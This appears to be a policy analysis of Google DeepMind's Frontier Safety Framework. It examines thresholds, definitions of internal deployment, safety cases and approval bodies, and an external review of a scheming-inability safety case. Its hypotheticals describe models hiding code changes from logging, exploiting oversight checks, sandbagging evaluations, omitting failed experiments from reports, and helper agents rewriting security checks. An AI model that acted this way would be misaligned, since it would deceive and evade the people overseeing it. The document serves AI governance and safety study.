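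The automation threshold fills some of the gap, because it still depends on what a model can do. A model that can replace a whole research team needs a review even if nobody has used it. If researchers have already sped up their work substantially with one version of a model, that may also count toward requiring a review of a later version from the same original training run, since Google generally treats the two as one model. But a model from a new training run would have no record of use, and the largest jumps in ability are likely to come from new training runs.

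The objection therefore holds against the wording of version 3.0, but it is weaker against what Google DeepMind did two months later. The company judged Gemini 3 Pro by its ability, and wrote that the model was "not yet capable" of substantially accelerating AI progress. If it keeps reading the threshold this way, it can identify a model that meets the threshold before the model is widely used, but the definition doesn't require this reading. Restoring the words "can or" would solve most of the problem, and a real speed-up would still count even when benchmarks failed to predict it, which is the useful part of the newer wording.

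### Assessments before public releases

Google can only apply the rule to models it has assessed, so the timing of assessments matters as much as the definitions. In version 3.0, Google commits to a risk assessment "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model." The following invented timeline shows what could happen if the company did only this:

- **January:** Google finishes training a new model. General benchmarks show that it is much better at writing software than the previous one.
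- **February:** A few hundred engineers try it out.
- **April:** Most of Google's AI researchers use it every day, and copies of it run experiments overnight.
- **August:** Google is preparing a public launch, so testers run the early warning evaluations. They find that the model has reached automation level 1.
- **September:** The governance function accepts a safety case, and Google releases the model to the public.

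The model was as capable in April as in August. If April's use was large-scale, Google should have had an accepted safety case by then, but nobody knew that the model had reached the threshold. Although the review came in time to protect the public when the model launched in September, it was five months late for Google's own researchers. If Google had cancelled the launch in July, the August tests might never have happened.

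Google has promised somewhat more than this minimum. In version 3.0, it also says it carries out parts of its risk assessment at various points during development, before and after deployment. General capability evaluations may follow each major stage of training, and their results help Google decide whether to do a full assessment. In the example, January's benchmark results would have been a good reason to run the early warning evaluations immediately. The framework allows this, but the only fixed occasion for assessing a new model is still its first external deployment.

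Alert thresholds can help here too. If the previous model had crossed one, Google would have had reason to expect problems with its successor and could have tested it in January. But the alert has to come early enough to cover the whole period until the next assessment, so the longer Google uses a model internally before releasing it, the larger the safety margin has to be.

Version 3.1 is more specific about models that undergo further training. Google checks various versions of such a model for material changes in capability since its last full assessment, which could reveal a problem before widespread internal use. A new frontier model still gets its full assessment "prior to the first external deployment." Google may skip that assessment for a low-risk release, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even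 if the model had reached one of the thresholds.

The first version of the framework had a testing schedule better suited to internal use. Google aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. It wanted models to trigger the warning while they were still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute and more than three months of fine-tuning progress away from a CCL. If the model in the timeline had ten times the effective compute of the last one tested, a test would have been due before training ended, regardless of Google's release plans.

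By version 2.0, Google had replaced this schedule with a stated intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly." So when it extended the review to internal deployment in September 2025, it no longer had a published schedule for testing models independently of releases.

### The stealth threshold in version 3.1

In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, which does not depend on a model's research ability. Stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model operates in. A model reaches the threshold when it has enough of both that, without additional mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

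A model reaches the stealth threshold if Google cannot rule out a danger, whereas the acceleration threshold requires evidence that a speed-up has happened. A model can therefore reach the stealth threshold before anyone has used it for real work, and well before it could replace a team of researchers.

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had an almost identical definition for a CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Version 3.1 moves the definition to the lower tier, which covers significant rather than severe harm, but adds criteria for accepting the risk, which the exploratory thresholds of version 3.0 lacked. It also drops a higher level for models that could undermine control even while Google monitored their written reasoning.

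When a model reaches the stealth threshold, Google promises to periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment. The assessments may consider the model's tendency to misbehave, its capabilities, and the strength of the company's defences. They must also cover high-risk internal deployments, the category that replaced large-scale internal deployments in version 3.1. If the company finds the remaining risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

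This process is lighter than the one for a CCL. The governance function must still accept the remaining risk before a high-risk internal deployment, but Google does not have to write a safety case. Google recommends no particular security level and only has to judge that its security is adequate. It can also accept the risk without relying on deployment mitigations if it considers the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. Suppose a model can tell when nobody is logging its actions and could use this to hide a code change. Google could approve it for work on its security systems because monitoring would catch the change, or because it is confident the model would not attempt it.

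Outsiders cannot easily predict when a model will reach this threshold. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and criticises Google for not explaining which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached it. It also argues that this is probably the most important of the new thresholds to get right.

The earlier tests for Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 give some idea of what Google might use. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro tasks from a 2025 paper by Phuong and others. In one test of stealth, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In a test of situational awareness, the model's settings prevent it from writing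 an answer as long as the task requires. It can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings.

The same paper argues that a model would need basic situational awareness, and stealth at the level of the best humans, to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The new threshold is for significant rather than severe harm, so it should presumably require less stealth. Google has not explained in the framework how much less, or whether these tests will determine if a model meets the threshold.

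## What counts as large-scale internal deployment?

Google doesn't define "large-scale internal deployment" in version 3.0, even though a model at an ML R&D threshold needs an accepted safety case before such a deployment. In version 3.1, Google replaced the phrase with "high-risk internal deployment," which it defines by what employees use the model for. A tool for a team of ten can therefore require a review even when a tool for the whole company doesn't.

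### The phrase in version 3.0

Google uses the phrase four times in version 3.0, and a close variant once. Two of the uses are in the summary of acceptable risk in section 1.6 and in the review requirement itself. The rest are in the passages around that requirement:

- In section 3.1, it explains that safeguards for ML R&D deal with different threats from those for misuse, and so include measures for large-scale internal deployments.
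- At the start of section 3.1.2, it describes its procedure for ML R&D as similar to the one for misuse, but with an "added focus" on these deployments.

- At the end of the section, it says the process lets it judge a model's risk before the model is "released or deployed internally at scale."

Google does not give a number or an example in any of these places, or say who decides what is large. It adds to the uncertainty in Section 1.5 by saying it will review safety cases for models at CCLs "before deployment," without mentioning scale. On its own, that wording would cover a trial with five people. But Section 1.5 refers readers to the later sections for details, so their narrower wording probably takes precedence.

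The nearest clue to what counts as large-scale is in Google's list of factors that a safety case should consider. The list includes the scope of the deployment, and Google says that "small scale and private deployments" may be much less risky than large or public ones.

This remark is of limited help. Google also makes it in its procedure for misuse, which covers only external deployments, and "private" there probably means a trial with a few outside testers. The public has no access to any internal deployment, so the word can't distinguish a pilot from a company-wide rollout. The remark is also about how to weigh risk in a safety case, not when Google needs to write one. It suggests that Google thinks risk grows with scale, but not how Google would measure scale.

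### Four ways to measure scale

Google could measure the scale of an internal deployment in at least four ways:

- It could count the people with access. This is the easiest measure, and it gives some idea of how likely it is that an employee will misuse the model.
- It could count the agents running. An agent is a copy of the model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. The more agents there are, the more work happens without anyone watching.
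- It could measure the computing power used. This would catch a few agents that work for weeks on very large experiments. Google would have to decide whether to count only the power that runs the model or also the power that its experiments consume.
- It could look at the permissions granted, meaning what the model can do without asking anyone. A model that can change software on which other systems depend can do more damage in a single action than one that only answers questions.

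The number of people using a model can be a poor guide to how much of its work goes unchecked. Suppose 50 researchers each run 100 agents overnight, and each agent makes 20 changes to code. By morning there are 100,000 changes. If each researcher can check 30 a day, people will check 1.5% of them. If 10,000 employees instead each ask the model one question a day and read the answer, the deployment has 200 times as many users, but people read everything the model writes.

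Google's use of Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026, shows how the measures can differ. Google first offered the model externally to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. The internal deployment was already large by number of people, with thousands of employees using the model for coding, research and writing, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*.

The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* also describes a demonstration in which a team of Argon agents applied memory savings across Google's data centres, freeing over 300 tebibytes. One person may be enough to start such a team, but if the agents could change software across the data centres without a person's approval, the deployment was large when measured by the agents' permissions. Google had already replaced "large-scale" by then, so these examples only illustrate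 ways to measure scale.

### A pilot that grows

In a hypothetical example, a company pilots a model that has reached an ML R&D threshold. The pilot starts with 50 researchers in January and reaches all 20,000 of the company's engineers in September.

| Month | People with access | Agents running at once | Share of research computing power | What the model may do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
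| January | 50 | 50 | Under 1% | Suggest code |
| March | 50 | 5,000 | 3% | Run experiments in a sandbox |
| May | 400 | 8,000 | 12% | Run experiments in a sandbox |
| July | 400 | 8,000 | 12% | Change shared training code |
| September | 20,000 | 60,000 | 25% | Change shared training code |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that is meant to keep the model away from other systems.

If the company treats a deployment as large-scale once it involves 1,000 agents, it needs an accepted safety case before the March expansion. If the threshold is a tenth of its research computing power, the review is due before May. If the threshold is permission to change shared code without approval, the review can wait until July. If the threshold is 1,000 people, the review can wait until September. By then, thousands of agents will have been working for six months, and the model will have been able for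 two months to change the code that trains its successors.

Which measure requires a review first depends on how the pilot is run. If the 50 researchers had let the model change shared training code in January, the permissions measure would have required a review before the pilot began, while a measure based on the number of people would still have required one in September.

Real deployments may also grow more gradually than this one. If a manager adds 20 people a week, there is no obvious launch to delay for a review, so somebody has to track the total.

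The size of a deployment also depends on whether separate pilots are counted together. If 20 teams each ran a pilot of the same model with 50 people, Google could count them as 20 small deployments or one deployment to 1,000 people. The requirement covers "large scale internal deployments of a model," which fits either reading. Counting the pilots together makes more sense for misalignment, because copies of the same model probably share the same flaws.

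### Should Google have set a limit?

There are good reasons not to publish a numerical threshold. A limit of 1,000 agents might seem high one year, but a single team might run that many overnight the next. If the limit were 1,000 users, a manager could avoid a review by stopping at 999 and giving each of them more agents. Scale is also only a rough guide to danger, so Google may want the freedom to review a small pilot with unusually broad permissions. Google says that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

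Google can already use judgement within the safety case, where the scope of the deployment is one of the factors. If it also decides case by case which deployments count as large-scale, it can decide whether it needs to write a safety case at all. An AI company has a strong incentive to use a good research model widely, so when in doubt it is likely to call the deployment small. An employee who disagreed would have no definition to cite, and outsiders could hardly ever show that Google had broken its rule.

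In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi discusses the trend towards holistic assessments, in which a company runs various tests and then makes an overall judgment. thezvi argues that this works if the company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but "utterly fails" if those in charge are only putting on a show. thezvi thinks the major labs' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything."

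Google gave no figure or example, which is hard to justify because it could have combined a fixed limit with discretion. For example, it could have required a review for any deployment with more than 1,000 people or 1,000 agents, and let the governance function demand one for smaller deployments. The largest deployments would then always get a review, and staying just under the limits would not guarantee an exemption. The figures would need regular revision, but Google had already promised to update the framework at least once a year.

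### The definition of April 2026

In the glossary of version 3.1, Google instead defines high-risk internal deployments as releases to its own employees "for use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios," such as "building internal security infrastructure" and "automating ML R&D."

In both examples, the model's work could cause harm far beyond the original task. A model that helps build the system controlling access to other models could leave a way to bypass it. A model that automates research could influence how the company trains and tests later models. A single agent might be enough to cause such harm, so it makes sense that the definition doesn't mention the number of users.

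Google doesn't explain why it changed the test. The new term resembles one from the exploratory section on misalignment in version 3.0, where Google suggested monitoring a model's reasoning in "high-stakes internal deployments," which it described as those with a significant risk of the model undermining human control. Google may have carried the idea over when it merged misalignment and ML R&D into one domain in version 3.1.

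The switch from "large-scale" to "high-risk" is easy to miss, even though it affects which deployments need approval. Version 3.1 lists six changes, including one as minor as the addition of a glossary, but omits this one. Google DeepMind's short note on version 3.1, which it added to the September 2025 announcement, doesn't mention it either. The original text by Flynn and colleagues remains on the same page, so someone who reads only the announcement will still find the old test. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also leaves the switch out of its own list of changes.

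Nothing in version 3.0 suggests that "large-scale" meant "high-risk," and the two terms cover different deployments, though Google may have regarded the new wording as a clarification.

The definition in version 3.1 still appears to be current, since Google DeepMind lists no later version of the framework.

Version 3.1 still treats small-scale and private deployment as a factor in assessing how much risk remains after mitigations. It also defines low-risk external deployments as "small scale and private releases" to particular outside groups. Google therefore now judges external trials by their size and internal deployments by their purpose. This is reasonable if the main danger outside is that some user has bad intentions, and the main danger inside is what the model does with the work it gets.

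### The two tests compared

The following deployments are invented. In each case, the model has reached an ML R&D threshold.

| Deployment | Large-scale under version 3.0? | High-risk under version 3.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight researchers use thousands of agents to automate their experiments | Not by people, but yes by agents | Yes |
| Three engineers have the model rebuild the system that guards model weights | Only by permissions | Yes |
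| Every employee gets an assistant that drafts emails | Yes by people | Probably not |
| Every engineer gets a coding assistant and may use it on security software | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty lawyers use the model to summarise contracts | No | No |

The first two rows show the main improvement. Google could have argued under version 3.0 that such small teams needed no review, but team size doesn't matter under version 3.1, and both projects closely match Google's own examples.

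The new test also settles most of the uncertainty about the growing pilot. The agents start automating ML R&D in March, when they begin to run experiments, so the review is due by then. It might be due in January, depending on whether suggesting code to researchers counts as automating their work. Either way, the company needs an accepted safety case while the pilot still has 50 users. Google doesn't say whether adding the other 19,950 people later would count as a new deployment that needs another review.

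If the email assistant only drafts messages for people to check, skipping the review seems sensible and leaves reviewers more time for dangerous uses. But if it can also read everyone's mail and send messages by itself, a misaligned model could find passwords, or write to an engineer in a manager's name and ask for a code change. Version 3.0 would have covered this assistant if Google measured scale by the number of users. Under version 3.1, somebody has to recognise that an ordinary office tool could enable a severe threat scenario, so Google may now miss assistants like this one.

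Outsiders would find this hard to check because Google hasn't published the scenarios in the framework. Google also doesn't specify whether "potential" means potential before or after safeguards. The first reading is better, because otherwise a team could argue that its monitoring makes the use safe and therefore doesn't need to be reviewed.

The word "severe" causes a further problem for models that have reached only the stealth threshold, which is meant for significant but not severe harm. Read literally, the definition exempts from approval an internal use that could cause only significant harm.

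### Who classifies a use?

Google doesn't say who decides whether a use is high-risk, which has to happen before the governance function can review it. In the section on governance, Google says it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities for assessing and mitigating risks across the organisation, but it doesn't list them. The commentary on version 3.1 criticises the section for not explaining who is responsible for which decisions or what happens when internal teams disagree.

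Google is clearer about low-risk external trials, which can skip the full capability assessment only if the governance function accepts the risk. It could adopt a similar rule for internal use, letting a team treat a deployment as low-risk only if the governance function agrees.

Without such a rule, the team that wants to use the model might classify its own project, and could make an honest mistake. Suppose a team describes its project as using a model to speed up software tests. Some of those tests check changes to the company's access controls, so a model that weakened the tests could let a dangerous change through. The team might not think of this as building security infrastructure, and then nobody outside the team would look at the project.

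General-purpose tools are even harder to classify, because their users keep finding new things to do with them. The definition refers to the use cases for which Google releases a model. If Google releases an assistant for writing documents and a researcher starts using it to write training code, the risk changes even though the purpose of the release hasn't. Google would have to notice the new use before it could block it or review it separately.

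### Agents that start other agents

The same difficulty arises when no person chooses the new use. Suppose an engineer makes a harmless request, asking an agent to find out why a program is slow. The agent starts 40 helper agents. One of them traces the delay to a security check and rewrites it, which means a model is now changing security infrastructure.

Google's definition refers to releasing a model to employees, so it doesn't settle how to treat helper agents when no employee started them or chose their tasks. If Google classifies only the engineer's request, the work doesn't count as high-risk, but if it classifies what each agent does, the work becomes high-risk partway through, when it's too late for a review before deployment.

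Counting agents would show that one had become 41, but not which of them was editing the security check. Permissions are more useful. If the first agent can't change security software or give its helpers permissions it doesn't have itself, the deployment stays within the use that Google approved. Google could then classify a deployment by everything its agents can do, instead of predicting their behavior.

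Monitoring could catch some of the remaining cases. Business Today reports that Google will monitor Argon's reasoning and actions during tasks, and that the system can stop a task if the model goes beyond what the user intended. This might stop the helper agent, but not necessarily a model whose user deliberately gave it high-risk work without a review, because that model would be doing what the user intended.

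OpenAI avoids some of these problems by reviewing models at an earlier and simpler point. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A model therefore needs a review before employees use it for practical work, whether ten people or the whole company will have access. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It adopted stronger safeguards after a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. In OpenAI's view, the incident showed why sandboxes alone are not enough to contain highly capable models.

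OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow down the release of models. Its boundary between research and internal deployment is also unclear. OpenAI's researchers can use models in sandboxes during the research stage, so the overnight experiments in the March pilot might count as research. But this boundary should be easier to check than Google's, since it depends largely on where the model is running, while Google's depends on what somebody thinks the work could lead to.

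## What must the safety case show, and who approves it?

Google has to show that its safeguards keep the added likelihood of severe harm at an acceptable level, and an unnamed governance function inside the company decides whether it has done so. The framework covers both points briefly. Google cites a 2025 paper as an example of a safety case. In that paper, its researchers argued that a Gemini model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Outside reviewers have since examined the paper in detail and found important gaps.

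### The three steps

In version 3.0's procedure for the ML R&D thresholds, Google first develops safeguards and a safety case together. Its teams choose safeguards and test how well they work in both internal and external use. Some of these tests are automated, and in others a red team attacks the safeguards. If the teams find a weakness, they can fix it and revise the safety case before the review.

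The governance function must then decide whether the safety case is adequate for each CCL the model has reached. If a model both accelerates research and can automate a team's work, its safety case must be adequate for both CCLs.

Once the model is in use, Google may update the safeguards and the safety case in response to monitoring. Material updates go back to the governance function. Google doesn't explain what makes an update material, how quickly the function must review it, or whether employees may keep using the model in the meantime. Suppose monitoring shows, three months after approval, that a research model has begun leaving failed experiments out of its reports. Google would have good reason to revise the safety case, but the procedure doesn't require it to suspend the deployment during the revision.

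The safety case also has no expiry date. The original approval can stand for as long as Google uses the model, unless monitoring reveals a problem or a new version is different enough to need a new assessment.

Google has become slightly less confident about what the process can achieve. In version 3.0, it wrote that the process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks. In version 3.1, it removed "reliably" from that sentence.

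### What the safety case weighs

In version 3.0, Google lists four factors for a safety case at the ML R&D thresholds:

- **How much the safeguards reduce the risk.** Tests might show, for example, that neither outside attackers nor the model itself is likely to get around them.
- **What could still go wrong, and how bad it would be.** This includes misuse, misalignment and the failure of safeguards, as well as any improvement in the model's abilities after the assessment.
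- **The scope of the deployment.** A small trial may pose much less risk than a large one.
- **The model's tendencies and the record of similar events.** If models at this threshold have often misbehaved, or people have often misused them, the safeguards have to be stronger.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Google wants coding agents to make 100,000 changes a night to its research software. In trials, testers submit 1,000 harmful changes and the monitoring catches 990, so it misses 1%. If the model is misaligned and one in every 10,000 of its changes is harmful, it makes ten harmful changes a night, and about 36 a year get through. In a pilot with the same model and safeguards but only 500 changes a night, one gets through about every five and a half years. The larger deployment therefore lets through 200 times as many harmful changes.

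Google would find some of these numbers hard to estimate. A tendency that shows up once in 10,000 changes may never appear in a short trial, and the 1% figure is useful only if the testers' harmful changes resemble the model's. The figure could also go out of date. If a later version of the model were more skilled and the monitoring caught only 90% of its harmful changes, ten times as many would get through. The second factor is meant to cover this, so a good safety case would estimate how much the model could improve before the safeguards became inadequate.

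For the misuse thresholds, Google lists a fifth factor, the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If another company already offers a model that is as helpful for cyber attacks and has weaker safeguards, Google adds little risk by releasing its own, because attackers could use the other one.

Google leaves this factor out of the ML R&D list. It doesn't give a reason, but the factor would make little sense for internal use. If a misaligned model sabotages Google's research, it doesn't help that a competitor's model could have sabotaged the competitor's research. The omission also makes it harder for Google to argue that its monitoring is good enough because other companies have none.

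Competitors' practices still matter for security. At every threshold, including those for ML R&D, Google may protect a model's weights less strongly than it recommends if it judges the weaker protection adequate. One example it gives of a good reason is that other companies protect similar models no better.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Google will consider the safeguards adequate if the evidence "suggests" that they have brought the added likelihood of severe harm down to an acceptable level. Each part of this standard is open to interpretation.

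In its definitions of the misuse thresholds, Google compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI, but it gives no baseline for ML R&D. It could compare a new model with having no such model, or with continuing to use the previous one. The second comparison would make each new model look safer than it is. If five models in a row each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of severe harm, each increase would look small, but the total would be half a percentage point.

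Google also doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable. If one in 10,000 of the harmful changes that got through in the coding agents example led to severe harm, the yearly chance of severe harm would be almost 0.4%. One reviewer might accept this for a tool that greatly speeds up research, including safety research, while another might think it far too high. Both could defend their view from the text, because Google says its decisions should be proportionate and balance safety with innovation.

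A numerical limit would have drawbacks too. Nobody has enough experience with models like these to estimate a 0.4% chance with much confidence, and a team that wanted approval could adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit. But Google could still have said, for example, that it would not approve a deployment if its red team could regularly get harmful changes past the monitoring.

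The word "suggests" sets a low standard of proof for a decision about severe harm. Google could have required stronger evidence for deployments where the model could do more damage, as engineers do in other industries.

### What changed in version 3.1

In version 3.1, Google changed "if, for example" to "if" in its summary of when it accepts a model's risk. This is better because it presents the two conditions, good enough safeguards and adequate security, as Google's actual criteria rather than examples.

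However, the change is smaller than it looks. "If" is weaker than "only if," so someone could still argue for an exception. The conditions also remain flexible, because Google judges the safeguards by considerations "such as" their effectiveness and may decide that security is adequate even when it falls short of the recommended level.

Other edits in version 3.1 give Google more freedom:

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
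|---|---|---|
| What Google prepares for a model at an ML R&D CCL | A safety case | An assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case as a supplement |
| How Google treats the four factors | The safety case takes factors such as these into account | The assessment "could" take them into account |
| What the governance function decides | Whether the safety case is adequate | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

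The third row could matter most. Suppose the members of the governance function believe that a model is safe, but its safety case is badly argued. Under version 3.0, they should reject the case and ask for a better one. Under version 3.1, they might approve the deployment anyway, because their decision is about the risk, and Google mentions the safety case only in brackets. Google may not have intended this. It still promises a safety case for every model at a CCL, and the most natural reading is that the case has to be convincing, though only the older text said so directly.

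Version 3.1 improves the standard in one way. Google now asks about the increase in harm "from the proposed deployment," which makes it harder to reuse a safety case for a different purpose. For example, if the governance function has approved a model for fixing ordinary software, Google would need a separate argument before letting the model rewrite Google's security systems.

### Who approves it?

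In both versions, Google calls the approving body "the appropriate governance function." The word "appropriate" suggests different decisions may go to different people. The function could be a committee of executives, a safety team or a single manager. Google does not say whether someone who wants to use the model may also help decide whether to approve its safety case.

Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google writes that it has a well-established and comprehensive internal structure, which includes legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems. Google does not name any committee or job title in the section.

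The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls this section "thin." The commentator wants to know, among other things, how escalation works and who can block a deployment.

The power to block a deployment is especially important. A safety reviewer might think nobody has properly tested the monitoring for a new research model, while the head of the research team says a delay would set the company back two months. If the reviewer can block the deployment, the research team has to produce better tests. But if the reviewer can only take the objection to an executive who is also responsible for research progress, that executive has a strong reason to side with the research team.

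A weak approval process can also affect how people write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues describe a failure known in older industries as "paper safety," in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They also mention Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases for AI harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Both problems are more likely if the people writing a safety case expect approval, because they then have little reason to look for evidence against their own argument.

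### The published example

When Google defines a safety case in versions 3.0 and 3.1, it adds a footnote to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper, from which the company later took tests for Gemini 3 Pro, contains a safety case for the internal deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, analysed its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

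1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned.

This is called an inability argument. Its advantage is that the researchers only had to show that a misaligned version of the model would fail, which is much easier than proving that the model was aligned.

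Phuong and colleagues supported the first premise partly by comparing models with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. If the company watches a model at least as closely as it watches its staff, the model would need similar skill to sabotage it.

For the second premise, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They reported that it did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the situational awareness tests. They concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and they expected this to hold for its immediate successors over the next four months.

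The argument holds as long as the model fails either the stealth tests or the situational awareness tests, because it would then lack one of the two abilities. If a model passed both sets, nothing would support the second premise, and Google would need a different argument, for example that its monitoring would catch the model or that training had made the model trustworthy. Passing both sets would not show that the model was dangerous or inclined to scheme.

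Google is also working to improve some of the abilities that, according to the argument, its models lack. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, because an agent that understands its surroundings can do more without help. They think the safety case should have explained what behaviour would invalidate it.

This makes the 2025 paper a poor template for reviewing internal deployments. It mostly shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to need safeguards. A model at an ML R&D threshold would probably pass many of the tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, so Google would have to show that its safeguards work against a capable model, as its own procedure requires.

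### An outside review of the paper

Barrett and colleagues belong to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published material.

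The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. The method divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Reviewers then look for "defeaters," doubts that could overturn a claim. A safety case succeeds if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their concerns, so that they would not influence one another. Some then checked the logic of each step, while others weighed the test results or looked for ways an internal model could cause severe harm. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to compensate for the fact that authors tend to look for evidence that supports their own case.

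The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case. By their account, Google DeepMind had, to its credit, already acknowledged ten of these in the paper. But they objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks from these doubts nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

#### An unclear claim

The main claim in the paper's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned." The argument in the text was much narrower and covered only harm by scheming. A misaligned model could also cause harm openly or through a bad habit learned in training, and the tests provided little evidence about either.

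The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android and Gmail. The difference matters because a harmful change to Android could affect billions of people. A few months after the paper, Google used a similarly vague term, "large-scale internal deployment," in version 3.0.

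#### The comparison with employees

The reviewers objected to the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and gave two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single faulty change got past the normal checks without anyone trying to hide it.

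The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence against the premise as the paper states it. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, whereas the paper is about deliberate sabotage. Google DeepMind could reply that a company looks harder for sabotage than for mistakes, but a check that misses an honest mistake may also miss a deliberate one that looks the same. The examples therefore at least mean that the premise needs supporting evidence, and the paper did not give enough. According to the diagram, "threat modelling and examples" would support the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph.

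They also doubted that overseeing models is much like overseeing employees, because models can produce more work than people have time to check, and the people checking it get tired or come to trust the model too much. In one of the paper's tests, models influenced people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

#### Narrow tests

The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked almost the same thing, so the reviewers counted them as about three separate tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the safety case, and that two others counted weakly against it.

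The tests also mostly examined the model by itself. The reviewers' own description of a deployed system had eleven components, including the model, memory, tools, monitoring and the people in charge. In real use, an employee might include in the instructions a fact about the model's surroundings that the model failed to discover in a test.

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is a harder problem. A model capable of scheming might have a reason to hide that ability, so a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that it is sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, but the reviewers found no argument in the paper that ruled out sandbagging.

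The reviewers found "moderate" support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in the tests. They found only "weak" support for the claim the safety case needs, which is that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. These labels are the reviewers' judgements. They decided against publishing numerical estimates because the inputs would have been too subjective.

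#### Was the review too strict?

The reviewers held the paper to the standard they would apply to a real deployment decision in a safety-critical industry. No AI company could meet that standard today. The reviewers noted that such industries often have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing alone.

The reviewers also could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the paper to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company cited it in the model card, a public summary of the model, but may have meant it mainly as research, which would make many of the missing details easier to excuse. The reviewers praised the paper for its clear structure and for publishing its tests, and wrote that its shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

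The criticism is still relevant to the framework because Google later cited the paper when explaining what a safety case is. If a case for a model that could automate AI research had the same gaps, a governance function that accepted it would be relying on an undefined level of harm, an undefined deployment, and an untested assumption about how well people can supervise the model.

### The case for approval inside the company

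The review also provides some of the best arguments for letting Google make the decision itself. The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing details that the company probably has, such as which teams would use the model, what access it would get and how people would supervise it. An internal body can get these details from the engineers.

Some of this information is also sensitive. A full safety case for a research model might explain how Google monitors it and where the monitoring is weakest. Sharing those details widely would help anyone trying to attack the system. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may have to restrict some material for security or commercial reasons.

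The speed of review also matters. This review took about four person-months and covered only one round of criticism, without time for Google DeepMind to answer and the reviewers to respond. A company that had to wait for several rounds before using each new model would fall behind its competitors, and might be tempted to call its deployments small or low-risk to avoid review.

The reviewers recommend naming Google DeepMind, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case that supports a deployment. This makes the company answerable for the decision and its result, and makes it easier for staff to criticise the case without seeming to attack a colleague.

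These are good reasons for Google to keep the final decision, but they do not show that it should decide without outside help. An internal body may know more about the system, but it also has more to gain from approving it. In one counter-case, the reviewers argue that even good tests cannot show that managers will resist commercial pressure, so a safety case should also describe who can veto a deployment. Google's description of its governance function does not include this information.

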